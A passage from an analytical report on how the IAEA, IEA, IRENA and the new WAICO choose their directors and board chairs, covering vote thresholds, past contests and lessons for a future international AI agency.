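The final step is approval by the General Conference, which gives every member state a say, including the large majority that have no seat on the Board. The conference can only accept or reject the Board's choice. Under the Board's rules, the Board must meet within 48 hours if the conference refers a matter back.

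Rauf dislikes the yes/no stage. He calls the idea of a leading candidate "somewhat bizarre", since one of two rivals will nearly always be ahead, and thinks a separate vote on that person invites governments to trade favours for the last few votes. He would hold the rounds without a break and, if no one won, start again with new nominations. In 2009, UN inspectors reported on alleged cases across the UN system in which candidates or their governments offered trips, gifts, jobs or contracts during election campaigns. Rauf suggests the IAEA may have become vulnerable to the same practices but names no case there.

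Rauf's objection overlooks a benefit of the yes/no vote. In a contest between two people, a government that prefers the trailing candidate keeps voting for that candidate. When only the front-runner is on the ballot, the same government has to decide whether it actively objects to that person, and it may find that it doesn't. Ambassadors usually cannot make that decision on their own, which is a good reason for a break, although the break also gives time for the deals that worry Rauf.

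### How the Board counts two-thirds

The IAEA's published accounts differ on how to count the two-thirds majority a candidate needs. The IAEA (2005) and its *Selection Process of Next Director General Commenced* (2008) put it at two-thirds of the 35-member Board, which would always be 24 votes. In June 2009, the IAEA (2009) described it as two-thirds of the votes cast.

The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require two-thirds of the members "present and voting" to approve the appointment of a director general. Since October 1957, the rules have defined these as the members who cast a valid vote for or against, so abstentions do not count. American diplomats in Vienna read the rule the same way in a leaked cable (WikiLeaks 2009).

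A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, which means at least twice as many votes for as against. That is 24 votes if all 35 members vote, 23 if one abstains, and 22 if two abstain.

This makes abstentions valuable. Suppose a candidate has 22 votes for and 13 against. Winning over one opponent makes the count 23 to 12, which is still short of two-thirds. But if two opponents abstain instead, the count is 22 to 11 and the candidate wins without gaining a supporter. Persuading a government to abstain is surely easier than persuading it to vote for someone it has publicly opposed. If the threshold were two-thirds of the whole Board, an abstention would hurt the candidate as much as a vote against.

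Twelve votes are enough to block an appointment when all 35 members vote. The number is still 12 if one or two members abstain, and it drops to 11 if three do. This matters for Laviña's complaint about the designated members, who hold 13 of the seats. They could block any candidate by voting together, but at least 12 of the 13 would have to agree if every member votes, and the 13 include the United States, Russia and China.

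A majority that found the threshold inconvenient could not easily lower it, because amending or suspending the Board's rules also takes two-thirds.

### The deadlock of 2009

ElBaradei announced that he would not seek a fourth term, and in October 2008 the new chair, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, invited nominations by the end of the year. She received two. Japan nominated Amano, its ambassador to the agency, and South Africa nominated its ambassador, Abdul Samad Minty.

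The Board split largely between rich and poor countries, with western governments generally behind Amano, according to PBS (2009). He led in all six rounds of voting, three on 26 March and three the next day, but never reached the required two-thirds majority. The Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head* reported that he got 23 votes in one round and 22 in a later one, when he needed 24.

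Because only votes cast count, a candidate with 23 votes fails only if at least 12 members vote the other way. The Board has 35 members, so all of them must have voted, and Amano would have won in March if just one of his 12 opponents had abstained.

After both candidates were defeated, the Board cleared the list. PBS reported that Feroukhi was expected to allow four weeks for new nominations, and there was talk of finding someone who could bridge the divide. By June there were five candidates, and Feroukhi held an informal poll in which one of them, Poncelet, got no votes. Three candidates went to the formal ballot on 2 July: Amano, Minty and Luis Echávarri of Spain. Nuclear Engineering International (2009) reported that Amano beat Minty in the final round with the necessary two-thirds of votes cast. The Board met the next day to appoint him.

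Reopening the nominations produced the same two finalists and the same front-runner. It may still have helped, because governments that had hoped for a compromise candidate could see that none had enough support. Some of them presumably settled for Amano, but this is a guess because the ballots were secret.

The delay did no visible harm to the agency. ElBaradei's term ran until the end of November 2009, and the process had started more than a year earlier, so the Board could fail to choose anyone in March and still have a successor ready on time. A new organisation can copy the IAEA's ballot rules, but it won't have a sitting director general whose term leaves time for another attempt.

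### The contest of 2019

Director General Yukiya Amano died in office on 18 July 2019. On 2 August the Board adopted a shortened timetable. Nominations would close on 5 September, the Board expected to make an appointment in October, and the new director general would start by 1 January 2020. Cornel Feruta of Romania, who had been Amano's chief aide, became acting director general and also stood for the job.

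His three rivals were Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso, Marta Žiaková of Slovakia and Grossi, who was Argentina's ambassador to the agency. The Board held two straw polls in October, and Žiaková was out of the race before formal voting began. The IAEA (2019) then published the result of each ballot. The last two columns below follow from those figures and the Board's rules.

| Ballot | Grossi | Feruta | Zerbo | Votes for a candidate | Needed to win |
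|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 5 | 34 | 23 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 | out | 33 | 22 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | out | 34 | 23 |
| 4 | 24 | 10 | out | 34 | 23 |

Zerbo's elimination freed five votes. Feruta gained three and Grossi one, which put Feruta ahead by 17 to 16. That lead would have won most elections, but Feruta needed five more votes to win. In the next ballot he lost three votes and Grossi gained four, and in the one after that another four members moved to Grossi.

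Nobody outside the room knows for certain why members changed their votes. They may have decided that Grossi was the better candidate, or they may have wanted to avoid a deadlock like the one in 2009 and backed the candidate who seemed likelier to reach two-thirds. Governments may also have struck bargains, as Rauf had warned in August. The vote counts are consistent with all of these explanations. Being the acting head was not enough to win, even though the agency was in a hurry.

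Eghtesad Online's *Argentina's Grossi to Head IAEA* reports that, according to diplomats, one member abstained in the deciding ballot. That made Grossi's 24 votes one more than he needed, and they would also have been enough under the stricter reading of the rule. It was the third ballot between the two finalists, so one more failure would have taken the Board to the yes/no stage.

The Board appointed Grossi by acclamation the following day, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general*. The General Conference held a special session on 2 December, and he took office on 3 December, four and a half months after Amano's death. A contested appointment in an organisation of this size probably can't go much faster, and the IAEA already had rules, a sitting Board and a tested ballot procedure.

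### The board chair

Choosing the chair is much simpler. Under the Statute, as printed in English in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), the Board elects a chair from among its members. Under the Board's rules, it does this at its first meeting after each year's General Conference. The chair serves until the same point in the following year and cannot be re-elected for the next term. If a chair cannot continue, the Board elects someone for the rest of the year. It elected a new chair mid-term in January 2025.

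The rules provide for a secret ballot with no nominations, but in practice governments tend to agree on a name beforehand. For instance, the Board elected Mikaela Kumlin Granit of Sweden as chair by acclamation in September 2019, according to the IAEA's *Ambassador Mikaela Kumlin Granit Takes Over as New Chairperson* (2019).

The rules do not mention regions either, but by custom the chair rotates among them. Kumlin Granit took over from Leena Al-Hadid of Jordan, and in 2024 Philbert Abaka Johnson of Ghana succeeded Holger Federico Martinsen of Argentina. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, so if they took turns, each would hold the chair once every eight years. Twelve members belonged to no area group in September 2026, according to VCDNP's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), and a state without a group cannot sit on the Board. It therefore cannot hold the chair, and it has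 no vote in the selection of a director general until the Board's choice reaches the General Conference.

For the agency's first two decades, another custom kept states with nuclear weapons from chairing the Board. The Board waived it in the late 1970s for Bertrand Goldschmidt of France, who had been on the Board from the beginning and was about to retire. An AI agency could adopt a similar custom for countries with frontier developers. This would give the other members some assurance about who controls the agenda, but it would also exclude the governments whose cooperation the chair most needs.

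The rotation works for the chair because the term is one year, so every region can expect its turn fairly soon and a weak chair leaves within months. It has never worked this way for the director general, who serves at least four years and often many more. A region that misses out on that post can wait decades.

During a contest, the chair calls for nominations, receives them, consults governments privately, decides when a consensus exists and announces the ballot results. In 1991 Laviña objected to the private consultations, which only the chair heard in full, and wanted the Board to base its decisions on what delegations said formally in meetings. The Board kept the consultations, perhaps because governments will admit things in private, such as their second choice, that they would never put on record.

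The safeguards against an unfair chair are modest. The chair remains under the Board's authority, and members can overturn the chair's rulings. Secret ballots with published totals make it hard to misrepresent the outcome once formal voting starts. But the chair is also a governor and can vote in the contest he or she is running. The rules do not require a chair to step aside when the chair's own country has a candidate, and they do not prevent one country from holding both posts. Argentina held both for a year from September 2023, with Martinsen as chair and Grossi as director general. Grossi had already been reappointed by then, so the overlap did not affect a contest.

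The 1991 calendar fits within the chair's term. A chair elected in September can open the process, run the consultations and complete the appointment by the following summer, as Feroukhi did despite the deadlock. The emergency in 2019 disrupted this schedule. Nominations came in while Al-Hadid was chair, and Kumlin Granit took over on 23 September, a few weeks before the voting. The handover does not seem to have caused trouble, probably because the Board had already adopted a detailed procedure.

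### The succession to Grossi

Grossi is now in his second term. The Board reappointed him by acclamation (Sramek, *Statement by the Chair of the Board of Governors*), and the General Conference approved a term that runs until 2 December 2027 (IAEA, *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General*, 2023).

Under the 1991 timetable, the IAEA was due to begin formally considering the next appointment in September 2026. Nominations would follow by early 2027, the Board would choose in June, and the conference would approve the choice in September. In early December 2026 Grossi was still making senior appointments. Digges (2026), in *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*, reported that Grossi had defended giving one of the agency's highest posts to Alexey Ferapontov, the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, whom Ukraine has sanctioned.

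The timetable may not hold, because Grossi is still running for UN secretary-general and came second in a recent Security Council straw poll, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026). If he wins, the Board will need a successor long before December 2027 and will probably use the shortened procedure of 2019. If he loses, he can seek a third term at the IAEA, since the Statute sets no term limit. To become a candidate, he would only have to tell the Board that he was available.

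## How the IEA chooses its executive director and board chair

The founding members of the IEA signed their treaty in Paris on 18 November 1974 and appointed an executive director at the first Governing Board meeting, held straight afterwards. The IAEA's founders had needed a preparatory commission and a year to do the same. At the IEA only sixteen governments had to agree, and many of the people at the meeting had just spent months negotiating with one another.

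### The treaty and the OECD's part

Under the treaty, called the Agreement on an International Energy Program, the board appoints the executive director. The OECD's council set up the agency inside the OECD by a formal decision, which limits the board to candidates whom the OECD's secretary-general has proposed or accepted.

The formal rules therefore give the secretary-general a veto. The IEA's official history of its first twenty years, published in 1994, describes two appointments. In 1974 the secretary-general proposed the candidate, and in 1984 the board chair proposed the candidate and the secretary-general agreed.

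The OECD secretary-general has a veto because the founders set up the IEA inside the OECD, and its staff, including the executive director, are formally OECD staff. The founders chose the OECD partly because it gave the IEA a pay scale, staff rules, translators and offices from the first day. In return, they let an outsider have a say in who would lead the agency. Only 16 of the OECD's 24 members joined the IEA at the start, but the secretary-general served all 24, including France and the others that stayed out. An AI agency that set up inside the UN or the OECD to save time would probably have to accept a similar arrangement.

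Members had good reason to care who got the job, because the executive director directs the staff whose finding triggers emergency measures, and a director whom members suspected of political motives could do real damage. If the group's oil supplies fall by 7% or more, the secretariat makes a formal finding. Members must then cut consumption and share oil unless a large majority of the board (now at least 23 of 30 members) votes within days to stop the measures. According to the IEA's own summary of its governance, using emergency measures requires unanimity, but the treaty requires that only for measures it does not already provide for.

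Neither document specifies how large a majority an appointment needs. According to the IEA's history, other articles imply that a majority is enough. The treaty defines the secretariat as the executive director and the staff, and lets the board take all decisions needed for the "establishment and the functioning" of the secretariat by majority. If this inference were wrong, every member would have a veto, because any decision that the treaty doesn't assign to a majority requires unanimity. The inference looks right, but the board did not have to test it in 1974 or 1984, when everyone agreed.

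### Who could block a candidate

The IEA uses weighted votes to determine a majority. Each member has three general votes, plus a share of 100 oil votes based on how much oil it consumes. Saeima's *Par Nolīgumu par Starptautisko enerģētikas programmu* (2024), the law by which Latvia's parliament approved the treaty, lists the weights that have applied since February 2022. The United States has 45 votes in total, 42 of them oil votes. Japan has 17 and Germany 10, while nine small consumers have only their three general votes.

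The 30 countries in that list have 190 votes in total. A candidate needs 114 of them (60%) to win, so 77 votes are enough to block a candidate. At least half of the members voting must also be in favour.

| Group | Votes | Can block alone (77)? | Can appoint alone (114)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45 | No | No |
| United States and Japan | 62 | No | No |
| The 20 EU members | 89 | Yes | No |
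| EU members, Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye | 105 | Yes | No |
| All members outside the EU | 101 | Yes | No |

The United States cannot block a candidate by itself. Even with Japan and Germany it would have only 72 votes, too few to block, so it needs at least three partners. The EU's members can block any candidate if they vote together, but they need votes from other countries to appoint one.

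The list leaves out Latvia and Norway. Latvia joined in November 2024, according to the entry for the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway takes part under a separate agreement and has three votes on questions like this one. If Latvia also has three, like Estonia and Lithuania, the total is 196 votes, a candidate needs 118 to win, and 79 can block. These totals don't change any of the answers in the table.

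According to the IEA's history, the founders designed the voting formula so that neither the United States nor the members of the European Communities (EC), the EU's forerunner, could pass or block a majority decision alone. In 1994 the 12 EC countries had 66 of 169 votes, two short of the number needed to block. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU a year later with 13 votes between them, which gave EU members enough votes to block without any change to the voting rule. Restoring the balance would be difficult, because changing the weights requires unanimity and EU members would have to vote to give up their power to block. If an AI agency's founders weight votes to balance two blocs, they should expect the blocs to change.

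The oil votes were also out of date by 1994, when the board still based them on consumption in 1973. The treaty calls for a review every year, but by then no government had asked for one, and the IEA's history suggests that members preferred not to draw attention to the question of voting. South Korea, now one of the world's largest oil consumers, has one oil vote in the current list, the same as Denmark, so the base year has probably not changed. Votes based on a country's computing power would go out of date much faster.

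Small members have some protection. Any sixteen of the 30 members can block a candidate, even the sixteen with the fewest votes, which together hold only 55 of the 190.

At the IEA, the 60% requirement is a share of all members' votes, including those not cast, so an abstention makes it as hard to meet as a vote against does. If the United States abstained, a candidate would need 114 of the remaining 145 votes. A large member that abstained to signal mild displeasure might therefore do more harm than it meant to. At the IAEA, a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so a government can help by abstaining.

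### Davignon and Lantzke, 1974

The board's first chair was Étienne Davignon, the Belgian diplomat who had chaired the negotiations in Brussels. Many delegates moved with him from the negotiating group to the board and kept their working habits.

The negotiating group had worked without formal rules of procedure because it wanted an oil-sharing system in place before the next disruption. On its first day, the board also put off writing rules until it had some experience, and decided to keep formal minutes only when it asked for them. Twenty years later it still had no general rules of procedure, and by the IEA's account nobody had seriously pressed for them.

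A board of strangers could hardly have worked like this. Davignon knew what each government had conceded to get the treaty, and the governments had seen how he handled disputes, so they needed less written protection against an unfair chair. But a different chair might have done nearly as well, because the treaty already settled who sat on the board, how they voted and which decisions bound them, and the member countries had just been through an oil embargo and feared another.

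Davignon's influence is clearest in the executive director's term of office. He declined to put to the board a proposal to appoint the first director for three years. The appointment had no fixed term, and he informally described it as being at the board's pleasure. A majority could have replaced the director at any meeting, but the first director stayed for more than nine years.

That director was Ulf Lantzke, a German energy official who had come to the negotiations as a member of his country's delegation. During 1974 he became special counsellor on energy to the OECD's secretary-general and head of the OECD's energy directorate, and he continued to attend the talks as the OECD's representative. By November he was well known to the governments and to the secretary-general, whose proposal the board needed, and observers took his appointment for granted. He took up his duties during the meeting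 that appointed him. The treaty formally entered into force fourteen months later, but the signatories had agreed to apply it provisionally from the first day.

Anyone outside the negotiations probably could not have competed with him. This mattered little in 1974 because every government with a vote had taken part in those negotiations, but it would matter more in an AI agency that hoped to bring in China or India later.

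### From Lantzke to Birol

Lantzke resigned in March 1984, some months after the search for his successor had begun. The board chair, Alan Woods of Australia, lived a long way from most of the governments he had to consult, so he asked Lantzke to help. They agreed to look for people with the right experience who might be willing to serve and whom members were likely to support by consensus. After interviews and consultations with every member government and the European Commission, Woods settled on Helga Steeg, who, like Lantzke, was German. The board appointed her at a special meeting on 15 May, and she started on 1 July.

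Few organisations would now let a departing chief executive help to choose a successor, still less a successor from the same country. The IEA's history reports no objection, but it is the agency's own account. The gap between directors also posed little risk to the members. Lantzke's deputy, J. Wallace Hopkins, ran the agency for three months as acting head. This did not need the OECD secretary-general's agreement because it did not count as a formal appointment.

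After Steeg, each executive director came from a new country. The encyclopedia article *International Energy Agency* lists directors from Britain, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Türkiye. No American has held the post. Lantzke and Steeg served without fixed terms, but the board now appoints directors for four years. Nobuo Tanaka and Maria van der Hoeven each served exactly four years, which made it look as if the job changed hands after every term.

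Fatih Birol, the Turkish economist who followed them, has stayed much longer. He took office on 1 September 2015, twenty years after joining the agency, according to *Fatih Birol*, a profile from SIEW, Singapore's annual energy conference. He had risen from junior analyst to chief economist, according to Cleaning Up's *Fatih Birol*, and had run the *World Energy Outlook*, the agency's best-known publication. The earlier directors had come from governments, the OECD or industry.

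As an internal candidate, Birol was easier to assess than an outsider because governments had been reading his work for years. He was also less likely to owe the job to one government's patronage. The founders of a new agency cannot promote from within, because it has no staff yet.

The board unanimously re-elected Birol in 2018, after a process that the IEA said members had started at their ministerial meeting the previous November. It did so again in March 2022, about seventeen months before his second term was due to end. IEA (2022) presented the vote as strong backing for a new era at the agency. Jennifer Granholm, the American energy secretary, chaired the meeting. She said she looked forward to working with Birol to speed up the shift to clean energy, according to *IEA reappoints Fatih Birol as executive director for third term* (Nair, 2022).

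Granholm's successor, Chris Wright, said in September 2026 that the United States would either reform the IEA or leave it. He wanted the agency to return to its core mission, and the Trump administration has called on it to focus on oil, gas and coal. The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's funding, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026).

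That threat could matter more to the next appointment than America's 45 votes. If Birol's terms run consecutively, his third ends in August 2027, and following the 2022 timetable would have meant a decision in the spring of 2026. Ministers met in Paris in February 2026. The chair's summary, in IEA (2026), acknowledged Birol's "strong leadership" but mentioned neither a fourth term nor a search for a successor. A large majority of the ministers stressed that the energy transition is important for fighting climate change.

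In November Birol was still in the post and urging governments to speed up electrification, as Euronews' *COP31* (2026) reported. The treaty does not limit the number of terms, so the board could keep him, or it could look for someone Washington would like better. The United States would need partners to block a fourth term, but it can leave on twelve months' notice without anyone's consent, and the other members would then have to replace its funding. The unanimity of 2018 and 2022 showed what governments wanted then, but it did not protect Birol against a change of government.

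### The board chair and the closed meetings

The board elects its chair by the same kind of majority needed to appoint the executive director, but in the agency's first twenty years it never held a formal vote for chair. Members usually agreed on a name during a break in a meeting, and the formal record gave only the outcome.

The IEA's history describes board chairs as elected "as individuals, not as countries". In practice, the board often chose a senior energy official from one of the larger energy economies who already led a national delegation and knew the other members. The chair served for a calendar year, could be re-elected, and stayed on if the board was not ready to choose a successor. The board considered geography when choosing vice-chairs, and often had one from North America, one from the Far East and one from a smaller energy economy. At times it added an ambassador to the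 OECD so that a vice-chair was always available in Paris.

The board elects a minister to chair each meeting of energy ministers, as the IEA reported when the board chose Sophie Hermans of the Netherlands for the February 2026 meeting. One earlier minister thought the role lasted until the next ministerial meeting, but few others at the agency agreed. The person who runs the consultations on an executive director therefore need not chair the meeting that makes the decision. In March 2022, Granholm chaired the meeting at which the board reappointed Birol, while Hiroshi Oe was the board's regular chair.

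The regular chair has considerable discretion because the board rarely votes. Typically the chair listens to the discussion, judges that there is enough support and announces a conclusion, which stands if nobody objects. In the early years the chair sometimes began polling countries one by one and stopped once the result was obvious. In December 1993 Australia, Canada and New Zealand refused to accept the next year's budget. The chair reminded them that a majority was enough and declared the budget adopted without a count. The three countries had 15 of the 68 votes needed to block it.

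So the voting rules matter even when no vote is held, because a government that knows it cannot block a candidate has little reason to insist on a vote and annoy the winner. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether every government wanted the winning candidate or a dozen had given up resisting.

The public sees very little of this process. As of 1994, the board had always met in private, and most of the agency's staff could not attend. The treaty and voting weights are public, and the agency announces whom it has appointed. But when it announced Birol's second and third terms, it did not name any rivals or explain how members had reached agreement. The IAEA, by contrast, published the result of every formal ballot in 2019.

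Information from closed meetings sometimes leaks. The oil trade press followed the search for Lantzke's successor from late December 1983 until Steeg's appointment in 1984. But such coverage is limited to what somebody chose to leak, so it is a poor substitute for a list of candidates. If members were already discussing Birol's successor in 2026, they had no obligation to disclose it.

### What a small club gains and loses

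Similar governments find it easier to agree on a leader. Every IEA member belongs to the OECD, and the founders all wanted protection against the same danger. In 1984, one chair could consult every government personally, and no general conference had to approve the result. The Soviet Union and its allies were not members, so the IEA was free of the Cold War rivalry that spoiled Sterling Cole's term at the IAEA.

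Even so, the American threat to leave the IEA shows that like-minded members can come to disagree. A small agency has fewer ways to handle such a dispute because one large member provides so much of its funding. In a near-universal organisation, other states can at least point out that no one else shares the objection.

The other drawback is that much of the world has no say in the choice. The IEA calculated that its "family" of members and associated countries accounted for about 40% of world energy demand in 2015 and over 70% a few years later. Much of that growth came from large emerging economies joining as associates, which gives them no vote on the executive director. They cooperate because the agency's data and advice are useful to them, and that may be enough for an organisation whose main obligations fall on its own members.

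During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, Finland, France and Iceland joined the IEA's emergency plan before any of them was a member. They shared the members' interest in keeping oil flowing, so it hardly mattered that they had not chosen the person who activated the plan. An AI agency of like-minded states could hope for the same help from non-members in an emergency that frightened everyone. But getting inspectors into a laboratory would be much harder in a country that regarded the agency's director general as a rival bloc's appointee.

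The IEA has admitted new members slowly. France stayout of the agency for nearly eighteen years before joining in 1992, and a Frenchman, Claude Mandil, became executive director in 2003. In February 2026, ministers unanimously invited Colombia to become the 33rd member, according to Down To Earth's *IEA ministers expand critical minerals mandate, deepen global partnerships*. They also agreed to start Brazil's accession and discussed India's. But the treaty is open only to OECD members, and India is not one. Before India could vote on an executive director, it would have to join the OECD or persuade every IEA member to change the treaty.

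## Who appoints the first leaders before the organisation exists

The IEA's founders could appoint Lantzke at once because they applied their treaty from the day they signed it. Most founding treaties take effect months or years after they are signed, and in the meantime somebody has to find offices, hire staff and draft the rules for choosing the leaders.

### The order of decisions

A founding usually has seven steps, and the governments that hold the vote change along the way.

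| Step | Who decides | What early joiners gain |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Each government for itself | A part in the preparations, and often the title of founding member |
| Preparatory commission | All the signatories, or a smaller group that the negotiators name | The first draft of the rules, the budget and the job description |
| Interim head | The commission, or the host state if there is no commission | Influence over who hires the first staff |
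| Entry into force | The states that ratify first | Full membership, with a vote |
| First board | The states that have ratified | Seats, while few others are competing for them |
| Election of the chair | The first board | A say in who controls the agenda and the consultations |
| Appointment of the director general | The board, sometimes with a conference's approval | A vote on a leader whom later members inherit |

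Signing the treaty normally shows only that a government intends to join. It becomes a member when it ratifies the treaty, which often requires a vote in parliament. Suppose 40 states have signed and ten have ratified when the treaty takes effect. All 40 may have helped to choose the interim head, but only the ten can vote on the director general. The other 30 may have contributed money and staff to the preparations, but when they join, the director general will already have been appointed for several years.

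How fast a country ratifies the treaty has little to do with its importance to the agency. A government that can accept a treaty by decree will often join the first board before one that needs a parliamentary majority. The United States, where a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, would probably be late even under a president who wanted to join. The country with the most frontier AI developers could therefore have no vote on the first director general.

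The preparatory commission's drafts do not bind the first board. But a new board whose only staff are those the commission hired will probably adopt most of what it receives, as the IAEA's Board did in 1957. A government that cares about the voting rule for the director general should therefore argue about it in the commission.

### IRENA's interim head

The founders of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) chose an interim head who left before the first regular appointment. Seventy-five states signed the agency's statute in Bonn in January 2009 and formed a preparatory commission. That June, in Sharm el-Sheikh, the commission chose Abu Dhabi as the interim headquarters and Hélène Pelosse, an official from the French environment ministry, as interim director-general. Germany, which had led the campaign for the agency, had wanted it in Bonn, and Austria had offered Vienna. Bonn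 got a technology centre instead, and Vienna got a liaison office.

The commission had to satisfy many governments at one meeting, so it was hardly choosing a chief executive on merit alone. Pelosse may have been the best candidate anyway. But when governments settle a headquarters and a leader together, some will accept the leader in exchange for something else they want, and those governments have little reason to defend the leader later.

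The statute took effect in July 2010, after 25 states had ratified it. Pelosse resigned in October, sixteen months after the commission chose her and before the members held their first assembly. Adnan Amin, a Kenyan who had spent years in the UN system, took over as interim head. The first assembly appointed him director-general in April 2011, and he served two full terms, until 2019.

Some of Pelosse's difficulties came from the post itself. Until the treaty took effect, no state owed IRENA a contribution, so she had to build an organisation on voluntary payments, much of which the host country had promised. She answered to a commission of signatories, many of which had not yet ratified. Governments also knew that a regular appointment was coming, so any that disliked her decisions could wait. These constraints can't fully explain her difficulties, because Amin worked under several of them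 for six months and then got the permanent job. However, he had the advantage of starting after the treaty was in force, with an assembly only months away.

The damage to IRENA was limited, perhaps partly because its first head was only an interim appointment. The IAEA's members put up with Sterling Cole for four years because they had given him a full term. At IRENA, Amin took over within two years of the signing ceremony, and nobody had to organise a vote to remove his predecessor. The agency had around 160 members by the time he left.

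### What WAICO's agreement provides

The 29 founding states of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, but the agreement has not yet entered into force. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in 2025. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

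WAICO's priorities are to help developing countries build AI skills, match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI governance, according to Sun and Zhou (2026) in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. They add that joining will not place "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development. WAICO will not inspect laboratories, and its first head will therefore have a job closer to running a development agency than to running the IAEA. Governments should find it easier to agree on such a person, since a director who hands out training places is little threat to any of them.

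Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. The agreement creates only two organs, a Secretariat and a Council that takes the decisions. The Council decides in plenary sessions, and two-thirds of all member states must be present. It first tries to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

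Every state that ratifies gets a seat on WAICO's Council, so WAICO needs no separate election for its first board. It therefore avoids the trouble the IAEA's founders had with their incomplete Board in 1957.

The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras finds nothing further in the agreement about the Chairperson's powers and presumes the Council will set them out in its rules of procedure. An annual election suggests a one-year term, but the Council may decide otherwise.

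The wording on geography could also mean different things. Of the first 37 signatories, 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. If the chair rotated equally among regions, each of the three European states would hold it far more often than each Asian state. If turns were proportional to each region's membership, an Asian state would preside in more than four years out of ten. An early Council will have to choose between these readings, or leave the phrase vague and bargain each year.

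It is less clear how the head of the Secretariat is appointed. Magliveras describes no procedure, and SESEC explains only that the Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. If the agreement leaves the question open, the Council will have to settle it, because no other organ can take decisions. The Council could then choose the head, set the head's term and write the job description by the same two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

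China could protect its interests as host without taking the top post. The International Mangrove Center (IMC), an intergovernmental body in Shenzhen, has a director general and two deputies. The host country appoints the deputy for administration and finance, according to the IMC's *Secretariat*. The IMC fills the other deputy post, for programmes and external relations, by open recruitment. A similar arrangement at WAICO would let a foreigner lead the organisation while a Chinese appointee managed the money and the staff. The more power the director general had to overrule the deputy, the more likely other members would be to see this as a concession rather than disguised Chinese control.

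### Votes in a very small Council

WAICO's agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so the Council could start work with three members. Magliveras worries about what so few states could decide. His concern is reasonable, but the arithmetic in both his examples is wrong.

In the first case, all 29 original signatories have joined. At least two-thirds of them must attend, which means 20 members. If only 20 attend and all of them vote, a decision needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives 13, but that would be 65%, just short of two-thirds.

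In the second, WAICO has three members and two of them attend. One vote out of two is only half, so both must vote in favour unless one abstains and the Council leaves abstentions out of the count, as the IAEA's Board does. Magliveras concludes that one vote in favour would be enough, but that is true only in that case.

The table applies the agreement's rules to Councils of different sizes. It assumes that consensus has failed and that nobody abstains.

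| Members | Must attend | Votes to win at minimum attendance | Votes to win if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

In a Council of three, no state has a veto, because any two can meet without the third and appoint whomever they like. If China and Russia were two of the three, they could choose the head of the Secretariat. Russia and the third member could also outvote China, but they would be very unlikely to do so because China would be providing the headquarters.

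The first three members lose their joint power to block when the ninth member joins. Decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so three members can block five others but not six. From then on, the newcomers could rewrite the early rules if they agreed among themselves. Replacing the head of the Secretariat would be harder than replacing a rule, because that person will have a contract and a term of office.

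As membership grows, absence becomes a problem too. A Council of 38 cannot take decisions if 13 members stay away. Some might stay away to prevent an appointment, while others might have small foreign ministries that cannot staff every meeting.

### How far WAICO has got

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July 2026: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports only that they signed, but SESEC describes them as "acceding", which usually means joining with full legal effect. If they had acceded, the agreement would already have had more than the three members it needs.

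A thirty-eighth state had become a founding member by 9 November, when a spokesman for China's foreign ministry gave that total and said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The standing committee of China's legislature had approved it on 6 November. Its one-sentence decision, published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), does not mention leaders.

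Russia came next. Its prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a government decree accepting the agreement, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification. The decree, which Russia published on 18 November, requires the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, as Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) also reported. So China, which hosts the organisation, apparently also keeps the count of ratifications.

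WAICO needs three approvals, and two are known, from China and Russia. It could come into existence almost as soon as one more government acts. A smaller signatory may already have finished its own procedure without attracting attention, but an approval at home counts only once the government has formally notified it. China took 113 days from signature to approval and Russia took 125, which is not slow for a treaty.

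WAICO does not seem to have a leader yet. SESEC wrote in August that it was "still finalizing its leadership and governance". The Chinese and Russian announcements in November name neither a head of the Secretariat nor a Chairperson. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that preparations were continuing. None of these accounts mentions a preparatory commission. Sun and Zhou wrote in July that China would work with the other founding members to get WAICO running soon, so the Chinese government is probably doing most of the work that a commission and an interim head would do.

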